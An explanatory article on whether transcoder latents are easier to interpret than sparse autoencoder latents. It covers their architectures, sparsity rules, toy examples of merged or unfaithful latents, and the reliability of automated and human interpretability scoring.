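# Are transcoder latents easier to interpret than sparse autoencoder latents?

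## What the two methods learn, and from which activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are two methods for breaking down the internal activity of a neural network. Both convert a list of numbers that means little to a person into a much longer list of entries, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for something recognisable, such as a Polish surname or a semicolon inside a citation. Both methods are used mainly on language models, in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Researchers have not settled which method gives latents that are easier to understand. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, judged the two about equal, while Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse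 Autoencoders for Interpretability*, scored transcoders well above SAEs. However, an SAE can learn from any of several places in a model, and the two papers compared their transcoders with different SAEs.

### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer, the standard design for language models, first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of blocks then adds to this vector, one block after another. In each block, an attention sublayer adds information from other tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately and adds its own result. The running total is called the residual stream. If h is the stream just before the MLP, the stream just after it is h + MLP(h). The Pythia models, which appear in several comparisons, instead run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP's input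 is the stream as it was before attention.

In its basic form, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, an MLP is two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

MLP(x) = V₂ σ(V₁x + c₁) + c₂

V₁ maps the input x into a wider space, σ acts on each coordinate separately, and V₂ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The coordinates of the wider space are the neurons. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated variant of this layer.

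A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded mainly to three kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and "many of" or "some of". Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and knowing that it fired is not enough to tell which of the three was present. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

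### Two dictionaries with one architecture

If concepts lie along directions that each involve many neurons, we need a way to find those directions. Sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists applied to natural images in the 1990s, looks for a large set of directions such that each data vector is roughly a weighted sum of only a few. The older algorithms solved a separate optimisation problem for every vector, which is too slow for a language model's activations. An SAE instead learns an encoder that computes the weights in one step.

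Dunefsky and colleagues use almost the same notation for the SAE and the transcoder. Below, a is whatever activation the SAE learns from, x is the MLP's input, and z is the list of latent activations.

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a | x |
| Latent activations | z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁) | z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) |
| Output | â = W₂z + b₂ | ŷ = W₂z + b₂ |
| Loss | ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁ | ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ |

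Each latent has an encoder vector, which is a row of W₁, and a decoder vector, which is a column of W₂. To compute the latent's activation, we take the dot product of the encoder vector with the input, add a bias, and apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The latent then adds its decoder vector, scaled by this activation, to the output. The first term of the loss penalises error in the output, and the second penalises activity in z. Training changes the dictionary's weights but not the model under study.

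Some authors call these units features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer that word because it emphasizes a unit's role in a computation, and they think it suits transcoders better than it suits SAEs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, say "latent" because a study has to establish that a dictionary's units match the model's own features. The distinction is worth keeping, since a latent is something a researcher trained, while a feature is a property that the model itself represents or computes.

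Dunefsky and colleagues write that SAEs and transcoders "differ only in their training objective", and later studies compare the two on matched architectures. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains one of each with the same number of latents and the same limit on how many may fire. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, also pairs SAEs and transcoders of identical architecture. Transcoders resemble the original MLP too. A transcoder is itself an MLP, with the same formula but different weights, many more hidden units, and only a few of them active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats an MLP with only its most active neurons switched on as a narrow transcoder.

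An SAE and a transcoder that share a formula can still differ in training, for example in how their weights are initialized. A common SAE recipe initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which makes sense when each latent should write back the direction it detected. In a transcoder, there is no reason to expect the direction a latent detects to match the one it writes, and Paulo and colleagues initialize their transcoder's decoder at zero.

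### How many latents fire

Three rules for keeping z sparse recur in the literature.

- **L1** adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent activations, as in the table, which silences many latents but also pushes the surviving activations below their proper size.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly.
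- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes a value through unchanged only if it exceeds that threshold.

Dunefsky and colleagues used L1 and Paulo and colleagues used TopK, so the two best-known comparisons differ in this respect as well.

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Under TopK it equals k, while under L1 and JumpReLU it has to be measured after training. L0 matters for any comparison because a dictionary with more active latents usually reconstructs better.

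A dead latent never fires on a stated sample of tokens, though thresholds vary. Korznikov and colleagues count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million, while Barez and colleagues suggest one in ten thousand as a possible threshold. Shi and colleagues cite experiments at OpenAI in which up to 90% of the latents in large SAEs died without countermeasures, and in which countermeasures kept the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. They also mention a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in which about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. The width of a dictionary is therefore a setting and doesn't measure how many concepts the model has.

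Early dictionaries for the six-layer model Pythia-70M show how these quantities vary together. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (Marks and Mueller, 2023) released two sets of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. SAEs in one set had 8,192 latents and an L1 coefficient λ of 0.001, and those in the other had 32,768 latents and a λ of 0.003. At the last layer, the narrower SAE had an L0 of 235 and 67% of its latents were alive, while the wider one had an L0 of 44 and 13% were alive. The two sets differed in both width and penalty, but Marks and Mueller attributed the dead latents to the larger penalty.

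Dense latents, at the opposite extreme, fire on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sets the threshold at 10%, and most authors use a similar one. Frequent latents can account for most of L0 even when they fall well below that threshold. In the fourth layer of the narrower Pythia-70M set, L0 was 175. An experiment in the discussion under the post removed the 2,041 latents that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, and L0 fell to just under 40. Those latents made up a quarter of the dictionary but about three quarters of L0, so two dictionaries with equal L0 can differ in how evenly their latents fire.

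Density also depends on k. When k is large, an SAE can use the directions that explain most of the variance and keep them active nearly all the time, much as principal component analysis would. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that this began at around k = 256 in GPT-2 small and was pronounced at k = 512. Paulo and colleagues used smaller values of 32, 64 and 128.

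### The skip transcoder

Sparsity limits a transcoder in a way that it does not limit an SAE. If k is 32, then as long as the same 32 latents stay active, the transcoder's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant, and it can vary in at most 32 independent directions. A ReLU MLP also behaves like a linear map within any small region of its input space, but that map has much higher rank, meaning that the MLP's output can vary in many more directions and is hard to approximate with a sum of 32 decoder vectors.

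Paulo and colleagues therefore add a second path that bypasses the latents:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Wskip x + b₂

Wskip is a dense matrix that is the same for every input. It can capture the roughly linear part of the MLP, leaving the latents to account for the rest. Training starts with W₂ and Wskip at zero and b₂ at the average MLP output, so the skip transcoder initially outputs a constant. What Wskip does in a trained skip transcoder is an open question. Paulo and colleagues suggest studying it with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts, but leave that analysis to others.

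The skip connection makes transcoders harder to compare with SAEs. An SAE cannot have one, because an identity matrix in the skip path would copy the input to the output without error and leave the latents nothing to learn. A skip transcoder therefore differs from an SAE in architecture as well as objective, and only the plain transcoder shares the SAE's formula.

### Where transcoders came from

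Max Li suggested the idea to Marks and Mueller, who tried it in their 2023 code repository (later papers cite it as Li et al. 2023). They called the results "MLP stretchers", thought them decent and took them no further. In January 2024 Adly Templeton and three colleagues at Anthropic proposed a more general version in a short note called "Predicting Future Activations", in which a sparse model reads activations at one point in a transformer and predicts those at a later point. They had tried this across the MLP's nonlinearity, across the whole MLP and, very tentatively, across attention. Both MLP versions gave interpretable latents, but the team could not yet say whether they were better or worse than an SAE's. A forum post, *Sparse MLP Distillation*, describes a similar experiment on a two-layer model of children's stories, with a sparse copy four times as wide as the original MLP. Dunefsky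 and colleagues ran the first thorough test later in 2024, and Paulo and colleagues added the skip path in 2025.

Transcoders were originally attractive for circuit analysis, which traces how earlier latents cause later ones. A path between SAE latents on either side of an MLP runs through many neurons and changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the direct effect of one latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector.

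### Three SAEs to compare with

A transcoder has one position per MLP. An SAE has a choice of positions, and three of them are plausible partners for a transcoder.

| Dictionary | Encoder reads | Decoder must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | MLP input | MLP output |
| MLP-input SAE | MLP input | MLP input |
| MLP-output SAE | MLP output | MLP output |
| Residual SAE | residual stream | residual stream |

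MLP input and MLP output are vectors of the same length, so the same architecture works for all four rows, but they belong to different spaces. The input is the sum of everything earlier in the model, while the output is what this MLP adds. A direction that marks surnames in the input doesn't necessarily mark anything in the output. A transcoder latent has its encoder vector in the input space and its decoder vector in the output space, whereas an SAE latent has both in one space, so no SAE can match a transcoder in both its encoder and decoder spaces.

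Which mismatch does less harm depends on what is being measured. Dunefsky and colleagues used MLP-input SAEs in their human study of interpretability because they wanted both encoders to work in the same space. Raters saw only the texts on which a latent fired, and the encoder alone determines which texts those are. To measure how faithfully each dictionary stood in for the MLP, Dunefsky and colleagues switched to MLP-output SAEs, reasoning that SAEs for MLPs are usually trained on those activations. Paulo and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues and *DifFRACT* all use MLP-output SAEs, whose reconstruction errors are directly comparable with those of transcoders.

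The phrase "only the objective differs" can therefore refer to two different comparisons. A transcoder reads the same vectors as an MLP-input SAE but has a different target, while it has the same target as an MLP-output SAE but reads different vectors. If transcoder latents prove easier to interpret than those of an MLP-output SAE, the reason may be that interpretable directions are easier to find in MLP inputs. A comparison with an MLP-output SAE alone cannot rule that out.

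The residual SAE is the loosest match because its target includes what attention and all the earlier blocks have written, most of which the MLP had no part in. Even just before the MLP, the residual stream is not quite the MLP's input, because the model normalises it first. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, read the normalised vector. Paulo and colleagues regard the residual stream as the one place where SAEs keep an advantage, since an SAE can train on it directly and a transcoder needs a component to imitate. They also suggest a way to make a transcoder predict the stream. Ignoring normalisation, the stream after the MLP is h + MLP(h), so adding the identity matrix to Wskip turns a prediction of the MLP's output into a prediction of the whole stream. This leaves W₁ and W₂ unchanged, so each latent still fires on what enters the MLP and helps predict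 only what the MLP adds.

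## Why the training target might change the latents

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that an SAE's objective covers one layer in isolation and does not depend on the computations that produce or use its activations. Any direction that helps compress the activations lowers the loss, whether or not the network uses that direction as a unit. A transcoder, by contrast, has to model what a component does, which is why Paulo and colleagues expected transcoders to do better.

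Korznikov and colleagues make the stronger claim that an SAE can reach a low error with latents that are "geometrically convenient but mechanistically unfaithful", whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across its whole range of inputs. A transcoder needs the right decoder vectors and has to add each one in the right contexts. If a latent fires in the wrong context, it adds its decoder vector where the MLP wrote something else, and the loss rises.

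### Two neurons that write almost the same vector

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose an MLP has two neurons that fire in unrelated contexts, one on surnames (x₁ = 1) and one on semicolons (x₂ = 1). Each input is otherwise 0, and the two contexts never coincide. When they fire, the neurons write

v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.98, 0.20).

These vectors have almost the same length and lie about 11.5 degrees apart.

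An MLP-output SAE receives only the MLP's output. If a latent's encoder vector points along v₁, its dot product with that output is 1 for surnames and 0.98 for semicolons. A latent that reads x₁ directly gets 1 for surnames and 0 for semicolons. Other features add noise to the MLP's output. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, a threshold halfway between 1 and 0.98 misclassifies about 46% of cases. With the same amount of noise on x₁, a threshold halfway between 1 and 0 misclassifies fewer than one case in a million.

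The SAE's encoder can instead point along v₁ − v₂, the best direction for telling the two outputs apart. This raises the margin to 0.20 and cuts the errors to about 16%, but the signal is weak, because the dot product of this unit vector with v₁ is only 0.10. Reading the output is still much worse than reading the input, but the gap is smaller than in the first calculation.

Training also does little to stop the SAE from merging the contexts. A single latent could write the average of the two vectors, (0.99, 0.10), which is a squared distance of about 0.01 from each. Merging them would lose only about 1% of the variance the two neurons contribute, and it would free a latent for something else. Anyone inspecting the merged latent would see it activate on both surnames and semicolons and call it polysemantic.

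A transcoder could also merge them. A latent that reads x₁ + x₂ and writes the average makes the same 1% error with the same number of active latents. The transcoder's target therefore allows separate latents but doesn't require them, and merging is still better whenever the latent this frees would remove more error elsewhere.

Training favors separate latents for the two contexts more strongly in an MLP-input SAE than in the transcoder or the MLP-output SAE, because the MLP-input SAE has to reconstruct x₁ and x₂ themselves. If these lie along perpendicular directions, a merged latent that wrote (0.5, 0.5) would lose half of their variance. So the transcoder's advantage over the MLP-output SAE in this example comes from taking the MLP's input, and an SAE trained on that input has the same advantage.

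Predicting the MLP's output from its input helps when two properties nearly always occur together in the input but the MLP responds to only one of them. An MLP-input SAE has to represent both properties, and it can use fewer active latents by representing the pair with one. The transcoder needs a latent only for the property the MLP responds to. If that latent also fired on the other property alone, it would write to the output when the MLP had written nothing.

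### A concept that is simpler in the output

Korznikov and colleagues make a theoretical case for SAEs as well as a case for transcoders. An SAE receives its target as input and only has to find a sparse code for it. A transcoder has to approximate a nonlinear map from its input to a target in a different space, learning at the same time what triggers each latent and what the latent writes. This is the harder optimisation problem, but in their test on a model whose MLP is sparse by design, the transcoder still recovered the model's units better than the SAE did.

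A second example shows a limitation of latents that read the MLP's input. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, and let the MLP write a vector v exactly when they have opposite signs. An MLP-output SAE can capture this with one latent whose encoder and decoder both point along v. No single ReLU latent that reads x can fire in exactly these cases. If one did, with encoder weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, adding the conditions for firing on the two opposite-sign inputs would cancel the weights and give b > 0, but adding the conditions for staying off on the two same-sign inputs would give b ≤ 0.

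1. It fires at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0.
2. It is silent at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0, and adding these gives b ≤ 0.
3. These contradict each other, so there is no such latent.

By the same argument, no single latent can fire exactly when the signs agree, so the transcoder cannot write v on every input through its output bias and use one latent to subtract it when the signs match. It needs two latents, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), each with decoder vector v/2.

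This doesn't obviously make the transcoder harder to interpret. Each of its two latents has a clear description ("x₁ positive, x₂ negative" and the reverse), and an ordinary ReLU MLP would also need at least two neurons to compute the function. But someone looking for the concept "opposite signs" would find it in a single SAE latent and split across two transcoder latents.

The skip transcoder needs only one latent. If u is x₁ − x₂, the MLP's output is v|u|/2, which equals v(ReLU(u) − u/2), and the skip path can supply the linear term −u/2. The latent fires only when x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative. In the reverse case, the skip path writes v by itself. The output is exact and fewer latents are active, but in half of the cases where the MLP writes v, there is no active latent to inspect.

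### The right output by a different mechanism

In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) tested whether transcoders learn the mechanism of the layer they replace. The layer computed the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU neurons per input. When trained on random sparse data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these pairs of neurons. Olah then repeated one data point, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, so that it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder now developed a latent that fired on this point and produced the output for all three inputs at once, and the latents for the three separate inputs changed so that they did not fire on it.

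The original layer does not treat that point specially. The extra latent appeared because it handles a frequent input with one active latent instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. So a transcoder can also learn latents that lower the penalty but that the network does not use, which weakens the argument that its training target rules them out.

Olah thinks the consequences are worse for a transcoder than for an SAE. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and that description is valid if its latents are monosemantic and explain the activations, even when it is awkward for studying computation. A transcoder is meant to describe how the layer computes its output, but it can be monosemantic and accurate on its training data while using a different mechanism from the layer's. The latent for the memorised data point would be easy to explain and would probably score well on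 an interpretability test, but it would mislead a researcher about how the layer works.

Olah adds that there is limited room for such divergence when each transcoder has to predict the true result of a single layer. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since a latent that takes its input at one layer can also help predict the MLP outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model of Boolean logic, they can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations and still match its behaviour.

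In the toy model, Olah could remove the spurious latent by adding a penalty for differences between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. A Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. Standard training doesn't include this penalty, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in transcoders for real language models, the Jacobians match poorly except for the latents that copy a single neuron.

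### How much the encoder can detect

Both worked examples depend on what an encoder can detect with one linear map and a threshold. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE with such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even where recovery is possible in principle. If an activation has M dimensions and the SAE has N latents, with N larger than M, the N values before the threshold are a linear map of M numbers. They therefore lie in a space of at most M dimensions, and a threshold cannot turn them into every possible combination of active latents. The shortfall from the best code is called the amortisation gap because the encoder uses one learned rule instead of a separate optimisation for each input.

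O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether a stronger encoder would produce latents that are harder to understand, as some researchers feared. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents. One was an ordinary SAE, one used an MLP with a hidden layer of 8,448 units as its encoder, and one used sparse coding, which searches for a code through repeated small adjustments. For 500 latents from each dictionary, GPT-4o wrote an explanation based on the examples that activated the latent most strongly, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 with the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for the other two.

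All three dictionaries took the same activations as input and reconstructed them, so the training target cannot explain the gap. The encoder's role is also unclear. Sparse coding is not limited by a one-step encoder, and it recovered the true codes better than the SAE did on synthetic data, but its latents scored no higher than the SAE's in GPT-2. O'Neill and colleagues suspected that they had trained it poorly, and they did not explain the MLP encoder's advantage. Their SAE used an L1 penalty, and they had not tried the experiment with TopK or JumpReLU.

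Later work has tried other encoders, with mixed results. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposed one that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next, so each later choice depends on what is still unexplained. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used an encoder that refines its code over five steps. On Pythia-160M, its reconstruction error was 0.148, against 0.179 for the same design with a one-step encoder, but repeated training runs agreed less on both the dictionary and the active latents. Accuracy on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, was 0.908, close to the 0.907 of the one-step version and the 0.909 of a standard TopK SAE.

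In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) traced the main problem to the dictionary. In controlled tests with known concepts, they kept an SAE's learned decoder vectors but solved for the best code separately for each input. This did not close the gap because many of those vectors pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, the same procedure recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from training.

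These experiments concern SAEs, but a transcoder has the same simple encoder. An MLP-output SAE is in one respect the more powerful detector because its encoder receives the input after the model's MLP has transformed it, which is how a single latent could detect opposite signs. If a more expressive encoder were all that mattered, we might expect MLP-output SAEs to be easier to interpret than transcoders.

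### Function prediction or reading location

A transcoder differs from an MLP-output SAE in what its encoder reads and from an MLP-input SAE in what its decoder predicts. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses separate symbols for the encoder's input and the decoder's target. If transcoder latents are easier to interpret, either difference might explain why.

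- **Function prediction:** the latents are better because training has to capture how the MLP turns its input into its output.
- **Reading location:** the latents are better because interpretable directions are easier to find in the MLP's input, whatever the decoder has to predict.

| Hypothesis | Transcoder compared with MLP-output SAE | Transcoder compared with MLP-input SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Function prediction | Transcoder easier to interpret | Transcoder easier to interpret |
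| Reading location | Transcoder easier to interpret | About equal |

Only the comparison with an MLP-input SAE can distinguish the hypotheses. Both may be partly right, in which case the MLP-input SAE should fall between the transcoder and the MLP-output SAE in interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute their result to the function-level objective, but they compared their transcoder only with an MLP-output SAE, so the difference in reading location would explain it equally well.

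In the two best-known comparisons, transcoders clearly beat the MLP-output SAEs of Paulo and colleagues but roughly matched the MLP-input SAE of Dunefsky and colleagues. This difference may come from where the latents read from rather than from the training target, but a language model did the scoring in the first comparison and human raters did it in the second, and the sparsity rules also differed.

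Even a well-matched SAE trained on the MLP's input would not cover quite the same concepts as a transcoder. The SAE has to represent everything that enters the MLP, including information that the MLP doesn't use but later layers do. If those unused concepts are simple, such as the identity of the current token, the SAE could score as well as the transcoder on interpretability, or better, even if training to predict the MLP's output does make individual latents easier to interpret.

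## How the interpretability of a latent is scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to examine one at a time, so most comparisons of SAEs and transcoders use language models as judges. In the usual method, automated interpretability, one model explains a latent and a second uses the explanation to predict where the latent fires. O'Neill and colleagues used this method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source pipeline for it, which Paulo and colleagues later used to compare transcoders with SAEs.

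### Writing the explanation

The pipeline first runs the model on a large body of text and records where each latent fires and how strongly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used 10 million tokens, in passages of 256. That was too little text for many latents. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 30% fired at most 200 times, and half of those never fired. Latents that never fire provide no examples to explain, so average scores leave them out.

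The pipeline then picks 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, in which the latent fires, marks the active tokens and lists their activation strengths. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a short description. For a latent that fired in phrases about returning, retreating and circling back, the explainer wrote a description that began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

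An explanation based only on excerpts where the latent activates most strongly tends to be precise but to fail on weaker activations. Using excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths can make the explanation too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues took four excerpts from each of ten bands of activation strength.

A clear latent can also score badly because its explanation is poor. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an AI agent propose competing explanations and test them on purpose-written prompts, which produced better explanations than writing them in one attempt. Wording is another source of variation. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a structured description language and got descriptions that were just as accurate but more concise and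 consistent. The choice of explainer may matter less once the model is large enough. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to a human's.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

In detection, a scorer model reads the explanation and a set of new excerpts, and decides for each excerpt whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the latent fires on them. Fuzzing mainly tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, while detection mainly tests whether it identifies the right contexts. An explanation that names a common token but omits the context the latent needs can therefore score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

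OpenAI researchers introduced simulation, the oldest of these methods, for neurons in 2023. The scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. A simulation score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance, whereas random guessing would score 50% on a detection test with equal numbers of firing and silent excerpts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama would cost between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation, compared with $588 by detection.

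To compare transcoders with SAEs, Paulo and colleagues ran detection and fuzzing on 100 excerpts per latent. The latent fired in 50 of them, five from each strength band, and did not fire in the other 50. Simulation used only the 50 excerpts in which the latent fired, so it did not test whether an explanation wrongly predicted activity in excerpts where the latent never fired.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a detection score is calculated. Suppose a latent fires strongly on Polish surnames and weakly on Polish place names, and the explainer writes "surnames". The scorer recognises 41 of the 50 excerpts on which the latent fires, and most of the 9 it misses contain only a place name. It also flags 6 of the 50 excerpts on which the latent doesn't fire, because they contain Irish or Spanish surnames. It is therefore right about 41 firing and 44 silent excerpts, an accuracy of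 85%. A different explanation of the same latent would give a different score.

| Explanation | Firing excerpts recognised | Firing excerpts missed | Silent excerpts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 41 | 9 | 6 | 85% |
| Surnames ending in "-ski" | 28 | 22 | 0 | 78% |
| Names of people and places | 47 | 3 | 23 | 74% |

The second explanation is too narrow and loses points for misses, while the third is too broad and loses points for false positives. "Polish names" would score higher than all three, so the score depends on the explainer as well as the latent.

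A high score doesn't prove that a latent is monosemantic. If a latent fires on both surnames and semicolons and the explainer writes "surnames and semicolons", the scorer can get nearly every excerpt right, because detection has no penalty for naming two unrelated things. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore an explanation's length. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) print an explanation of this kind for a latent in Pythia-6.9B, which covers both the word "security" and the abbreviation "oz".

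The even split between firing and silent excerpts also makes the test much easier than predicting a latent's activity in ordinary text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimate that a typical latent fires in fewer than one relevant context in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a latent would fire in 100 of a million excerpts. The explanation "surnames" would correctly flag 82 of these, but it would also flag 12% of the silent excerpts, or about 120,000. An explanation with 85% accuracy on the test could therefore be wrong in more than 99.9% of its predictions that the latent fires. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention that their earlier attempt to replace a model's latent activations with predicted ones gave mostly negative results.

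### Tests that need no explanation

Paulo and Belrose object to relying on explanations because each prompt and setting used to produce them can change the score, and because a person may understand a latent intuitively without being able to sum it up in a sentence. They propose two tests that work directly from excerpts.

In intruder detection, the judge sees five excerpts and has to find the one that does not activate the latent. The other four come from the same decile of the latent's activation strength. The intruder activates other latents, and randomly chosen tokens in it are marked so that the judge cannot identify it by a lack of marks. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

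This test penalizes a latent with two meanings more than detection does. If a latent fires equally often on surnames and semicolons, half of random draws of four excerpts contain three of one kind and one of the other. The single excerpt then looks about as out of place as the real intruder.

The second test, example embedding scoring, uses no judge. A small embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and the score reflects whether excerpts that activate the latent are closer to each other than to excerpts that don't. This is fast, but the model embeds each excerpt as a whole and is not very sensitive to which token activated the latent.

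Anthropic published two further tests in August 2024. In the sort eval, the judge sees the strongest examples of two latents and decides which latent another excerpt activates, so chance accuracy is 50%. The test is harder when the latents have related meanings, and it was partly meant to find out whether such latents can be told apart. In the contrastive eval, a model writes two sentences that differ in one concept, and the judge predicts which of them activates a given latent. Anthropic designed this test because a latent that seems to represent flowers may activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

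The Anthropic team chose among its metrics partly by checking that scores improved as the SAE's training loss fell, because it already strongly believed that a lower loss means better latents. The chosen metrics therefore can't serve as independent evidence for that belief. The team also thought the tests probably couldn't distinguish SAE variants of similar quality. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since used the sort eval to compare transcoder latents with neurons, once with only the strongest activations and once with samples from the whole range.

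### Do model judges agree with people?

Paulo and Belrose ran intruder detection on 56 latents from four SAEs they had trained on MLP outputs in the small language model SmolLM2 135M. Human accuracy averaged 65%, more than three times chance. It was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. All of the paper's experiments use SAEs, although its abstract also mentions transcoders. The results therefore cannot show whether model judges are equally reliable on transcoder latents.

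Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely agreed with the human judges about which latents were interpretable, with a correlation of 0.84. People usually did somewhat better than the model, which suggests the model was not relying on patterns people could not see. The choice of judge mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of only 27% and a correlation of 0.64 with the human results. The human judges were the authors, and most latents had only 10 to 20 human trials.

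Among the other methods, fuzzing came closest to human judgement. On the same 56 latents, its correlation with human intruder accuracy was 0.69, against 0.50 for detection and 0.48 for example embedding scoring. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues had earlier asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular excerpts, using a four-point scale. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

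Weak activations were harder to interpret. Human accuracy in the intruder test rose to 78% on the strongest activations and was lower, but still well above chance, on the weakest. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even on the weakest. A variant of the test measured whether a latent's meaning changes with its activation strength. All five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different strength band. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time when it came from the weakest band and the other four came from the strongest. Accuracy should have been close to 20% if most latents simply signalled that one concept was present. A comparison that uses only strong activations can therefore make a dictionary look more coherent than it is.

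### Scores from random models

A judge that agrees with people can recognise a coherent pattern, but the pattern might not be something the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions at the start of training and versions whose weights they had replaced with random values of similar size. They ran fuzzing on 100 latents from each SAE.

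The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where chance is 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped across the layers. The random model's SAE latents were about as easy to explain as the trained model's, even though a random transformer cannot have learned anything about politics or grammar.

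Latents from randomised models may score above chance because a transformer that gives each token a fixed starting vector can carry that vector forward in a recognisable form, even with random weights. One such latent fired on the word "small" and another on "tasks". These are real regularities in the activations and are easy to describe. In a control condition, Heap and colleagues destroyed this regularity by drawing a new random vector every time a token occurred, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

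Another measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low when the latent responds to one token and high when it responds to many. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and a high interpretability score. In the random models, most latents had low entropy, and the high-entropy ones tended to have poor explanations. The trained models thus had abstract latents that the random ones lacked, but the average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

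Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs miss what trained models learn, and they cite contrary results. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that automated scores differed clearly between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. The gap between trained and random models was also larger in Pythia-70M than in the bigger Pythia models. In chess, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from untrained ones. Average scores seem most misleading in larger language models, where a dictionary can fill up with latents for individual words.

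### Random directions in the dictionary

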